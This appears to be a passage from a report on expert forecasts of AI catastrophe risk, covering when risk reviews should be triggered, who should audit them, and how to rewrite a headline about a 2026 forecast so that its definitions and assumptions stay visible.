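Most workshop participants wanted events like this, and not just a fixed timetable, to trigger a review. Other triggers could include the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack. Somebody has to watch for these events, and the people with the best information, such as records of how criminals use an AI model, often work for the company whose product is under review. Participants thought that no organisation should both help a company with its risk model and audit it.

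A log can contain only the assumptions that somebody has noticed. One specialist's answer to David Manheim rested on an assumption about public health that came out only because he asked for a reason. People who disagree with the estimate may uncover more assumptions if they are asked to read the log. Publishing everything could be dangerous, since a detailed list of what stops people from making a virus would help someone trying to make one. Jackson and colleagues report support for publishing the general findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies.

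### Rewriting a headline

A newspaper summary such as "experts put AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050" would leave out nearly everything a reader needs to interpret LEAP's 2026 forecast.

| What is missing | What to add | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | The same experts gave 62% for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion |
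| Panel | Computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists | Concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration gave 20% for a different, more extreme event by 2100 |
| Pooling rule | The median | In an earlier survey of AI researchers, the mean was 14.4% and the median 5% |
| Disputed premise | How fast AI progresses by 2030 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
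| Observed evidence | No such catastrophe has happened, and nobody has scored forecasts of one | In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear link with views on long-run risk |

A full version could read:

In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists how likely AI was to cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. The median answer was 2%. It was 1% assuming slow AI progress until 2030, and 5% assuming rapid progress. These figures are the panel's opinions. No such catastrophe has ever happened, and researchers don't yet know whether good short-term forecasters are also good at forecasting one.

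This separates the panel's answers, which the institute observed, from the panel's beliefs about AI. It still omits, for example, how the institute chose the panel and whether different wording would have changed the answers.

Headlines rarely have room for every assumption, so it helps to know which to keep. How the disaster is defined matters most here, because moving to the smaller disaster multiplies the probability by 31, while moving from slow to rapid AI progress multiplies it by five. A one-sentence version could say that the median expert on one panel puts the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%, or 5% if AI progresses rapidly this decade.
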